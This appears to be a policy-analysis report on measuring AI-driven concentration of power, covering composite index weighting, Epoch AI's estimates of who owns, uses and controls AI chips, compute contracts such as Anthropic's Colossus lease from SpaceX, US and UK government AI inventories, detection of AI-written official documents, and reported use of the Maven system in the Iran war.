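Suppose company A scores 0.9 for compute and 0.2 for government contracts, while company B scores 0.5 for both. With equal weights, A leads by 0.55 to 0.50. If contracts count twice as much as compute, B leads by 0.50 to 0.43. The data don't determine which weights are right. Evaluators have the same problem when they combine tests. NIST has piloted a composite score for AI systems called CoRIx, and is still working on how to weight its parts and carry uncertainty through to the total.

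Concentration of power has no answer key to check a measure against, as a cyber test does with its hidden string. Wallach and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence that researchers can use. They can ask whether the measure looks reasonable to people who know the subject, covers all the important parts of the concept, agrees with other measures of the same thing, and predicts what it ought to predict. For example, a power index should presumably give high scores to actors that later get their way against opposition. Predictions about extreme AI-driven concentration would be the most important but also the hardest to test, because extreme concentration is rare and the AI-driven form has no past cases.

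Mushkani adds more mechanical checks. Two people code part of the data separately to see whether they agree, and the index is recalculated without each of its four parts in turn to see whether the ranking changes. These checks can show that an index is fragile, but even a stable ranking may measure the wrong thing.

A measure that works for one purpose may fail at another. American authorities chose a score above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index as a sign that a merger might harm competition, but that threshold has no established meaning for political control over compute.

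### What carries over from model evaluation

Model evaluators would bring some useful habits to this work, though the institutes are still acquiring a few of them. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on CAISI's research blog, acknowledges that many AI evaluations lack a precise statement of what they measure. It lists construct validity, uncertainty and baselines among the open problems. An institute that takes these problems seriously for models should be quick to ask whether chip ownership is a good proxy for control.

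Model evaluation and the measurement of power overlap more in their statistical methods than in their subjects. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates a person's hidden ability along with each question's difficulty and discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies it to language models, treating prompts as questions and safe responses as correct answers. NIST's *New Report* (2026) describes how CAISI used a related technique to estimate the hidden capabilities of 22 models. V-Dem's model belongs to the same family. It estimates a hidden value for each country, with an expert's thresholds corresponding to difficulty and the expert's reliability to discrimination. A statistician at a safety institute could probably learn to work on V-Dem's data within weeks.

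But the data are much sparser than in model evaluation. Evaluators can put every question to every model, whereas most V-Dem experts rate only one country. Pemstein and colleagues note that placing everyone on a common scale is rarely a problem in educational testing but potentially a severe one for V-Dem. An institute could hire experts on many countries' AI programmes, but few people would know enough about several programmes to link the ratings across countries.

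Setting thresholds in advance is another habit worth keeping. Competition authorities do this with the HHI, although they raised their 1982 thresholds in 2010 and later returned to the original ones.

A monitor also needs a careful threshold for deciding that an indicator has changed. V-Dem treats a difference as real when the 68% intervals of two estimates do not overlap. If the estimates were independent and equally uncertain, this would happen about 16% of the time even when nothing had changed, so a monitor following fifty indicators could expect about eight false alarms each time it compared two years. V-Dem's true rate is probably lower, because the same experts often rate both years and their errors partly cancel, but a monitor would want a stricter rule before telling a minister that power was shifting.

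Controlled experiments and repeated trials do not carry over from model evaluation to measuring concentration. Suppose a country's compute HHI rises in the year after its government restricts chip imports. The restriction may have forced out small buyers, or two companies may have merged, or the records may have improved. Researchers can compare the country with a similar one that had no restriction, but the two will differ in other ways, and there may be no similar country.

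Each new run of a model gives evaluators new evidence, and NIST shows that running more trials of each question makes estimates of the model's accuracy more precise. Rating an institution more often may add little new evidence. For decades after the Second World War, experts gave several northern European countries the same high ratings. Counting every year separately would have made V-Dem's experts look remarkably reliable, so V-Dem treats a period in which no expert changes a rating as a single observation. Checking the same ownership register every day would likewise reveal little about whether the register was right.

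Uncertainty also means something different when measuring concentration. Evaluators can calculate the error that comes from using a limited set of tasks. A list of data centre owners may already include every owner researchers can find, but others may be missing, or the names may conceal who is in charge. No formula based on the listed shares can estimate the resulting error. Estimating it takes investigators or the legal power to demand the missing records.

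### Whether power should have an index at all

Many political scientists would object to any attempt to measure concentration of power. Kim and colleagues say that common mistakes in measuring power include reducing it to resources and expressing it as one number. They call a single absolute measure of an actor's power over everyone else "futile", because a company may have great power over universities and little over an army. Theorists disagree about whether power is even one thing. A bad index could also do harm, because if it stayed flat, government officials might take this as proof that nothing was wrong.

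The case for an index is mostly practical. A minister can act on a number more easily than on 936 entries, and published numbers have changed policy before. Kim and colleagues cite the Human Development Index, which helped broaden economic policy beyond income and growth. A way to set priorities is useful when experts disagree about a large subject, and concentration of power seems to deserve attention. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts placed power centralisation among the five likely sources of the most severe harm over the next five years. But this forecast of harm doesn't measure how concentrated power is today.

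A better answer to the objection is to publish separate indicators. V-Dem releases several hundred, along with five overall indices based on different definitions of democracy, so a reader who rejects one definition can still use the rest. A power monitor could do the same for compute, government use, surveillance and markets, without having to decide how much surveillance equals a 10% market share.

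Using separate indicators avoids the problem of choosing weights, but each indicator still requires a choice of actor. In the example of the five owners, a monitor should publish both 1,229 and 5,041, and state what legal powers the government would need for the higher figure to be correct. Lawyers could then dispute the claim about legal powers without disputing the data.

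## Compute: who owns it, who uses it and who controls it

Compute is probably the best documented of the four kinds of data a power monitor would need, because AI chips are expensive and most of the companies that sell them publish accounts. But the owner of the chips may not be the one who controls them. A cloud company may own chips that an AI developer uses, while their contract determines which of the two can change what the chips are doing.

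### Estimating who owns the chips

There is no public register of AI chips, so researchers have to estimate who owns them. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, announced the most detailed public attempt so far. Epoch first estimates how many chips each manufacturer has sold, mainly from the manufacturer's revenue and the average price of a chip.

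It then converts the chips to H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit calculations per second each chip is rated to do. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Google's TPUv7, one of the AI chips Google designs for itself, is rated to do about 2.3 times as many calculations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The ratio may be different on real work.

The hardest step is working out who owns the chips. Google and Amazon kept the chips they designed, at least until the end of 2025, so Epoch AI counts those as theirs. Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the world's AI compute, has many customers and often sells through companies that assemble servers. It tells investors that roughly half of its data-centre revenue comes from hyperscalers, a few very large cloud and internet companies. Epoch divides this revenue among them using analysts' estimates, which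 attribute about 21% of Nvidia's 2024 data-centre revenue to Microsoft, for example.

Epoch then looks for contradictions in the companies' accounts. Applying the analysts' figure of 11% for Meta to 2025 would mean that Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending had fallen while Meta was building rapidly for AI, so Epoch raised the figure to about 13%. Epoch also allows for discounts. If hyperscalers buy a fraction h of the chips and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, each dollar buys them (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times as many chips as the average price implies. If h is 0.5 and d is 0.1, that is 0.95 ÷ 0.9, or about 6% more chips. Finally, Epoch runs the calculation many times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, and reports the median and the range of the middle 90% of results.

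Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents out of roughly 20 million, or a quarter. The 90% range for Google is 4.25 million to 5.85 million, or 21% to 29% of the world total if that total is right. The range for CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, is much narrower, at 811,000 to 866,000, because the company has published how many chips and how much electrical power it has.

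The combined share is probably more reliable than each company's share. Nvidia's statements limit how much its largest customers can have bought in total, so if Epoch has given Microsoft too many chips, it has probably given another hyperscaler too few. The figures cast doubt on Stead and Hobbs's statement that three companies control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, because Meta has roughly 10% and Oracle a few per cent, which leaves less than 60% for Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

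Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Adding them would raise the Chinese share to between 6.5% and 13%.

Epoch has also published lower figures for the five American companies, so a reader may come across "over 60%" where the current estimate is 71%. Epoch's "around 60%" covers only Nvidia chips, and so leaves out Google's large stock of its own chips. Another figure, "about two-thirds", appears in an Epoch post and covers all chips, but probably reflects a mistake. Epoch had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from those of unnamed "other" owners and so counted them twice, which inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. Epoch corrected this on 15 April (Epoch AI, 2026). With a world total of 21 million instead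 of 20 million, the same holdings make up 68% rather than 71%. The mistake hardly affected the trend, since the uncorrected share also rose by about seven points.

Estimates for a single type of chip can be much less accurate. In March, Epoch AI (2026) cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its own figures. Epoch AI had inferred the earlier number from one group of data centres.

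Even with perfect counts, someone would have to decide who owns the chips. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the investment and construction partners Crusoe and Blue Owl own at least part of the site, Oracle reportedly buys the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI counts the chips as Oracle's, but says it assigns ownership informally. It advises against using its figures to judge companies' assets, because a joint venture may own the chips or a company may have pledged them as security for a loan.

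### Counting users instead of owners

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, so a list of owners leaves out two of the leading AI developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five developers use for research, training and running their models. The table compares this, in millions of H100-equivalents, with the compute that each developer or its parent company owned at the end of 2025.

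| Developer (parent company) | Owned | Used by the developer | 90% range for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Almost none | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind (Google) | 4.98 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | Almost none | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta) | 2.31 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (SpaceX) | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 |

OpenAI moves from unranked to first. Google, by far the largest owner, falls to a close second because it rents many of its chips to other companies and uses others for search, advertising and similar products. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle drop out of the ranking, partly because they rent out so much and partly because Epoch doesn't yet have good evidence about Microsoft's and Amazon's own AI research.

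Concentration looks lower when measured by use rather than ownership. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute, whereas the five largest owners had 71% of all the chips sold. But these developers aren't necessarily the five largest users. By Epoch's median estimates, Meta used about 830,000 H100-equivalents for purposes other than frontier AI, mostly recommending posts and advertisements, which is more than SpaceXAI, one of the five, used for everything.

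OpenAI's share of AI compute depends heavily on which chips are counted in the total. The May 2026 essay puts it at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so fewer are in operation than have been sold. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation and OpenAI used 11% of them. If it takes two quarters, the total falls to 12 million and OpenAI's share rises to nearly 15%. If all 20 million sold are counted, its share is under 9%.

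The evidence behind the five estimates varies a lot in quality, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which reached 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. To convert power into compute, Epoch has to know which chips the data centres used. If they were all H100s, 1.9 gigawatts would have run about 1.3 million of them. The same power would have run enough of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to match the computing power of about 2.3 million H100s. Epoch assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips followed Nvidia's sales and estimates the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services gives 1.64 million, which is close enough to be reassuring.

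Epoch estimates DeepMind's compute at 1.58 million H100-equivalents. It starts with Google's 4.98 million and assumes that 69% were in operation. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business, and Epoch assigns DeepMind 35% of that half and 57% of the other, or 46% overall (4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 = 1.58 million). Nobody outside Google knows the true shares, so they account for most of the uncertainty. Epoch acknowledges this, and also calls its split of Meta's chips "vibe-sy".

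The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the comparison. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud services in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which is hard to reconcile with the memo's figure, though Anthropic may have paid less for its chips or added most of them late in the year.

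Some compute has more than one plausible user. When a business uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, the model runs on Microsoft's chips, which OpenAI can't move to its own research. Epoch leaves this compute out of OpenAI's total. Including it might raise that total by up to a quarter. Epoch includes similar compute in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for it. Each choice is defensible, but they make the comparison between the two companies less exact.

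The age of the data is a bigger problem for a monitor meant to give early warning. Epoch published the table's figures more than eight months after the date they describe. OpenAI's compute had been quadrupling each year, and at that rate it would have almost tripled in the meantime.

### Who can take the chips back

Controlling chips here means being able to cut off a tenant, move the chips to other work or dictate what they run. This is different from owning or using them, and Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows why control should be measured separately.

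In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, near Memphis, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 provides about 280,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. SpaceX owned less than 3% of the world's AI compute at that time, so it would hardly stand out in the HHI or any other measure of ownership. But SpaceX also develops AI models that compete with Anthropic's, and it could take back a large part of Anthropic's compute.

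How quickly it could do so has been hard to establish. Under the agreements described in SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, later called the deal a 180-day lease. A short term lets SpaceX reclaim the chips if it needs them to train its own Grok models, as The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* points out.

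Musk had also claimed a "right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The press release did not mention this condition, and Euronews (2026) could not confirm that it was in the contract. If it is, and Musk alone can decide what counts as harm, the notice period might offer Anthropic little protection.

*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies told the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Under the terms SpaceX described in June, either side could have left by early November 2026. In October, Anthropic's prospectus disclosed amended agreements that neither side can leave before April 2027, so anyone still relying on the June terms would have put the earliest exit five months too early. The amendments also made the deal much larger. Anthropic may now pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*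 (2026).

Companies that rent chips can also have power over the owners. A single customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. CoreWeave could have more legal control over its chips than Microsoft does and still depend too heavily on Microsoft's business to risk a dispute.

Some actors can redirect chips that they neither own nor rent. The US government's export controls determine which American chips Chinese companies may buy. As of early 2026, those companies could still rent advanced chips in data centres outside China, though the US government could presumably end this by changing the rules. Nvidia also has some influence. It invests in neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, partly to stop a few hyperscalers from dominating the market for its chips.

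To find out who controls compute, a monitor would have to read several kinds of contract. Cloud agreements set out who can end or suspend the service, how much notice they must give, and who has priority when chips are scarce. Leases and joint-venture agreements determine who runs a site. Loan agreements give lenders rights over chips if the borrower stops paying. Supply contracts affect who receives new chips first, and government contracts may reserve capacity for the state. But Google can move chips away from DeepMind without a contract, so a monitor could find out about that decision only from Google's internal budgets.

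Very little of this is public. Private companies seldom have to publish their contracts, and even public companies can often keep theirs private. When SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its agreements with Anthropic, SpaceX did not file them, on the grounds that either side could leave at 90 days' notice, the same term that gives SpaceX so much control. Outsiders know as much as they do largely because both companies were preparing to sell shares in the same year.

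### What evaluators know and what they would have to learn

Evaluators at the safety institutes would bring useful knowledge to this work because they run large models and understand what training runs require and what it costs to keep a model working for hours. They could improve on the H100-equivalent by measuring how different chips perform on the same tasks, instead of relying on the manufacturers' specifications. A chip that is good for running models may be less good for training them, so the evaluators might publish separate conversions for the two uses. They could also judge whether a developer's stated compute is plausible given the models it trains and the number of people it serves.

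But they would learn more from such work about what the chips can do than about who owns them. Model documentation won't help much either. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform and found that developers seldom disclose the hardware they trained on.

Most of the evidence about who owns and uses compute is in financial accounts, and model evaluation doesn't teach people to read them. For example, Epoch wanted to know whether Meta was already renting many chips from CoreWeave in early 2026. CoreWeave reported revenue of about $2 billion for the quarter. Two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 45% and 20% of it, and no other customer provided more than 10%. So Meta was paying at most $200 million a quarter, about a third of what its contract would eventually require.

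When Nvidia attributes half of its data-centre revenue to "large cloud service providers", it appears to exclude Meta, which doesn't rent out chips. Its term "hyperscalers" does include Meta. Epoch estimates that if cloud providers account for half of the revenue, adding Meta raises the share to about 60%, so treating the two terms as the same could produce an error of ten percentage points.

Leases also affect the estimates. Oracle rents most of its data-centre buildings, so a comparison with companies that build their own would understate the share of its capital spending that goes on chips. Customs and shipping records can help investigate smuggling. One allegation against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is that its data centres contained tens of thousands fewer chips than it had ordered from Nvidia. To test this, investigators would have to compare orders, shipments and the machines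 in the buildings. Satellite images help to date construction. Epoch used them to estimate, with some uncertainty, that Colossus 2 still had only its first 110,000 chips in January 2026.

An institute could hire people with these skills or use Epoch's figures, which are free. Repeating Epoch's work would add little. An institute could contribute more by obtaining information that Epoch can't get, and its relationships with developers might help. OpenAI and Anthropic know how much compute they use, and as tenants they hold copies of their cloud contracts. But sharing those contracts would go well beyond the model testing they have agreed to, and the contracts may well forbid it.

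A public monitor would need at least the following data beyond Epoch's:

- Chip sales by final customer, in numbers of each type of chip, including sales through server assemblers. These would replace the analysts' estimates.
- The owner, operator, tenants and location of every large data centre. Epoch can't say in detail who holds roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute. Location alone wouldn't be enough, because, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes, customers can often use the machines from another country.
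- The capacity that each large tenant reserves and uses every quarter, with separate figures for internal divisions such as DeepMind and for Chinese companies that rent abroad.
- The terms on which owners, lenders and governments can suspend a tenant, reclaim chips or demand priority, with every amendment.
- Export licences, customs declarations and records of resale, which inspectors could check against the chips on site.

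The tenants' figures and the contract terms seem the most valuable. Better sales data would narrow the range for Google, but Google is almost certainly the largest owner anywhere within that range. DeepMind's range is so wide that it could have ranked anywhere from first to third among the developers at the end of 2025. There is no public estimate of who controls compute.

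## Government deployments of AI

A complete register of chips would not show what governments do with the AI that runs on them. A ministry can use the same model to summarise its meetings or to choose whom to investigate, and only the second use gives it more power over people.

Whom the AI replaces also matters, because people can refuse orders. Several South Korean military commanders did so during the 2024 constitutional crisis and probably prevented something worse, according to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by the research organisation Forethought. A monitor would therefore want to know where AI has replaced people whose refusal could prevent harm.

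### What to record about each deployment

A useful record would cover the agency, the function, the supplier, how far the system acts by itself, how many people it affects, the legal basis for using it, and who can stop it. The table compares these items with what American agencies must report each year under *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that collects the federal inventory of AI uses.

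| What a monitor needs | What American agencies report |
|---|---|
| Agency | Agency and bureau |
| Function | The problem the AI should solve, and its outputs |
| Supplier | The vendor's name, where there is one |
| Autonomy | No direct question, only whether the use is "high-impact" |
| People affected | Whether the system involves personal data or uses demographic variables, but no number of people |
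| Legal basis | No question |
| Who can stop it | For high-impact systems in full use, whether there is a fail-safe and a way to appeal, but no responsible official |

American immigration and border agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to compare a person's face or fingerprints with government records. According to FedScoop, a news site about federal technology, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) inventory lists the app as in use since May 2025, but the public first learned of it from journalists. The standard inventory form has no questions about how many people the agents have scanned, under which law, or who could order them to stop.

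What an agency may do with AI can change quickly. OMB lets an agency's chief AI officer waive particular risk controls for a specific system if the officer justifies the waiver in writing, reports it within 30 days and publishes a summary. DHS went further in October 2026. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement in the updated policy, including its prohibitions on particular uses. A monitor who recorded a prohibition but missed its waiver would be wrong about what the department can do.

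### The American inventory

The latest US federal inventory of AI uses, which OMB published in April 2026, lists 3,611 for 2025. About half of them, 1,818, were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies had retired roughly 9% of the total and were still developing or buying most of the rest.

Estimates of the growth in federal AI use cases since 2024 vary widely because they start from different totals for 2024. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 105%, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%. GovExec uses a 2024 total of 1,757, presumably an early count, since OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) had reached 2,133 by January 2025.

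The 69% increase in disclosed AI uses overstates new use. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to changes in reporting, including the addition of research projects. Without NASA, the total rose 51%, from 2,115 to 3,186. Clearer instructions from OMB probably account for some of that increase too.

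The inventory leaves out the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, and AI in other agencies' national security systems. The Pentagon must still report waivers of the government-wide risk controls, which might reveal a little. The inventory also omits AI that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, used in other agencies. For twenty common uses of commercial software, such as drafting documents or writing code, agencies normally need only confirm that the use exists. They can withhold entries from the public on the same grounds that freedom of information law allows, but not to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment.

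Some systems are missing for less obvious reasons. According to the legal affairs site Lawfare, records that campaign groups obtained through a lawsuit show that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, while the public inventory listed 23. Some of the unlisted tools may have qualified for an exclusion, but readers of the inventory could not have known they existed. DHS revised its inventory in July 2026, months after OMB's deadline, and a policy lawyer told FedScoop that the changes were "puzzling and uneven". In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE still fell short of minimal standards.

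The "high-impact" label is meant to identify the most important uses of AI. It applies when AI is the "principal basis" for a decision, and an agency can avoid it by having an official approve each result. Agencies presumed that 110 uses were high-impact and then decided that they were not, often on the ground that AI was not the principal basis. Brookings also found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded since 2024, including nine in law enforcement at the Department of Justice. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to judge whether AI played any part in a decision. More than 85% of the entries for deployed systems that agencies do label high-impact lack some of the required information about risk.

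The high-impact label also has little to do with political power. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, including one that summarises clinical data. Two tools at the Administration for Children and Families may be more interesting to a power monitor. They search job descriptions and grants for conflicts with the president's orders against diversity programmes. Checking an entire agency's compliance used to require many officials to cooperate, and tools like these could let a few people do it.

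The number of listed uses is a poor measure of a supplier's importance. GovExec found Microsoft's Copilot in 102 inventory entries and Anthropic's Claude in 25, but one entry might cover a whole department or a small trial. The administration has since ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software, after the company refused to allow its use for surveillance and autonomous weapons. An annual inventory would show the effect of that order only months later.

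### The British transparency records

British departments publish a separate record for each tool under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records in May 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, reports 125 in April 2026. Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an independent collection, had 136 records from 73 public bodies by August.

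The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record when a tool deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect them. This is wider than the American "principal basis" test because it covers tools that only score or sort cases for an official to decide. But tools for internal work don't count, so a civil servant's use of Copilot to summarise a meeting doesn't require a record.

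The scheme covers the Ministry of Defence, unlike the American inventory. It excludes organisations outside the Freedom of Information Act, such as the intelligence agencies, and is voluntary for local councils and police forces. Departments can make a record vaguer to protect security or commercial secrets. They should publish nothing about a tool if they could not confirm its existence in reply to a freedom of information request.

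The number of AI tools in use is unknown. In February 2026, Murray, then a technology minister, acknowledged in a written answer to Parliament that no single mechanism counts them all (*Government Departments*, 2026). The question also covered the level of human oversight of AI-assisted decisions, but Murray's answer referred only to general guidance. The government has published records for every relevant tool it had identified in its departments by March 2025, but outsiders can't tell which tools it missed.

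The requirement is a policy, not a law. Officials enforce it through spending controls, so a team must promise to publish a record before it receives money for a tool. This gives the team a strong reason to comply, but a tool that needs no new funding might escape the check.

### Contracts

Contracts can reveal a lot about secretive organisations, because a supplier usually wants to be paid even when its customer would prefer to say nothing. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) cites a collection of procurement records from late 2025 in which the Chinese military explicitly asks for tools based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

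The company that signs the contract may not have made the model. According to press reports cited by Brookings, the Pentagon used Anthropic's model Claude in its attack on Venezuela through a contract with the data company Palantir. Anyone searching the Pentagon's contracts for Anthropic's name would have missed this use. This problem is common, because contractors helped develop 72% of the fully deployed systems of known origin in the federal inventory. Most entries in the inventory give no details of how the system was developed.

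A contract also shows what an agency bought, which may differ from what its staff use. An agency might buy 10,000 licences that hardly anyone uses, or add AI to a system it bought years earlier. The contracts that matter most for power may be the hardest to find. According to the UK government's *Guidance to Procurement Policy Note 025*, British public bodies can exempt a contract from some or all procurement law on national security grounds, although they have to justify each exemption.

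### Looking for AI in what governments write

Atkinson and O'Bryan looked for AI-generated text in public government documents, a method that doesn't depend on disclosure. Their pilot study, for a July 2026 workshop in Seoul, covered 3,068 documents from ten government sources, six Chinese and four American.

The researchers used a commercial detector called Pangram, which splits a document into passages, classifies each one, and reports the fraction that appears to be AI-generated. They averaged these fractions for each source in 2021, 2024, 2025 and the first months of 2026. They estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which redraws the documents at random many times, with repeats, to see how much the average varies. The 2021 documents predate ChatGPT and provide a baseline. The average for every source that year was 0% or 1%, which suggests that the detector rarely labels human-written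 official prose as AI-generated.

These are the results for the six sources that matter most in 2026:

| Source | Documents | Average share flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper | 100 | 14% | 9–21% |
| Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator | 100 | 13% | 7–19% |
| China's science ministry | 42 | 11% | 2–21% |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 10% | 4–17% |
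| News from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | 13 | 8% | 0–20% |
| White House science office | 5 | 0% | 0–0% |

Only the first four are statistically significant, meaning that their intervals exclude zero. The other four sources all scored 0% or 1%. They were three collections from the Chinese government's website and the AI-related entries in the *Federal Register*, the American government's official journal.

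The interval for the White House science office has zero width because all five documents in the sample scored zero, so resampling them always gives zero. Even if 45% of the office's releases contained AI text, a sample of five would include none of them about one time in twenty. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest that the signal is strongest close to policymaking in China and further from it in the United States. The American finding therefore depends mostly on the *Federal Register*, where 86 documents averaged 1%.

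It is also unclear what the scores mean for power. An average of 13% could mean that AI wrote all of 13 documents in every 100, or a small part of every document. The contributors to *Military Review* are mostly serving officers and defence researchers, so its score may reflect their personal use of AI more than any AI the Army has deployed.

Paraphrasing or deliberate disguise can fool the detector, and few independent tests have measured its accuracy in Chinese. It can't identify which model produced a text. Pangram, which sells the detector, helped fund the study. More fundamentally, the method can't detect AI that chooses military targets, scores benefit claims or watches a crowd, because these uses may not produce any published text.

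Still, the method takes few resources and anyone can repeat it. Atkinson and O'Bryan propose running it every month on a fixed set of sources and treating a jump as a reason to search contracts or interview people. That seems an appropriate use of this kind of evidence. They also warn that publishing the results could lead to false accusations, or encourage a race if one country thought its rival was adopting AI faster.

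The study shows that machine-learning skills can produce an indicator of government AI use. Much of the work, including the data checks, would be familiar to model evaluators. The researchers had Claude inspect a sample of 200 documents, and it found some pages that contained little more than a link to the real text. They then searched the whole collection, found 29 such pages, and recovered the text for 28. Evaluators could strengthen the method by testing the detector on Chinese and English official documents of known authorship.

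### The Maven system in the Iran war

None of these sources would have revealed much about the American military's use of AI in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute that strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

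Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June 2026 The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision.

Forethought explains why a developer should be expected not to know how a government uses its model. Government contracts often require zero data retention, so the developer keeps no record of what users asked or what the model answered. Much of the work is also secret. In Maven's case, another company also stood between Anthropic and the military. This is a serious problem for the safety institutes, which usually learn about a model by asking its developer.

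Press reports on Maven identify the agency, the main supplier and the system's general function. They don't establish how much the people who approved the strikes relied on the system. "A human makes the final decision" could describe an officer who spends an hour checking the evidence or one who approves a list in seconds.

Forethought proposes requiring agencies to log their use of AI comprehensively and to treat the logs as federal records. It also proposes automatic alerts to oversight bodies and more capacity for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to examine national security deployments. It suggests that people outside government file systematic freedom of information requests and maintain a public tracker of orders, directives and contracts.

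In August 2026, the US National Archives advised agencies that using AI does not automatically create a federal record (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*). Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their interactions with AI.

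Complete logs would help an auditor find abuse but, like a register of data centres, they could also be misused. A leader could use them to find disloyal officials, so it matters a lot whether the logs go to Congress and the courts or stay with the executive.

### What evaluators could add

In March 2026, CAISI, as the American centre was then called, signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles central purchasing for the federal government. The agreement concerns USAi, a platform on which agencies can try out and adopt generative AI. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the centre will help agencies test AI's performance and security in the work their staff do. The partners will also produce guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards.

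The agreement gives the evaluators a role in how agencies test AI, and some contact with the people who use it. NIST did not announce any access to usage logs, count of deployments or duty to publish what the centre learns. The agencies themselves will use the measurement tools. The agreement is also meant to help agencies adopt AI that works, not to measure concentration of power, and a system for identifying the government's critics could pass every test of performance and security.

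The evaluators' skills would be most useful for measuring autonomy, which the American form hardly covers. With an agency's permission, evaluators could record how often officials reject a system's recommendations and how long they take to decide. They could also insert test cases with known mistakes and count how many the officials catch. If officials caught only 10 mistakes in 100, it would be misleading to call them a check on the system. Few other areas of power monitoring allow controlled experiments.

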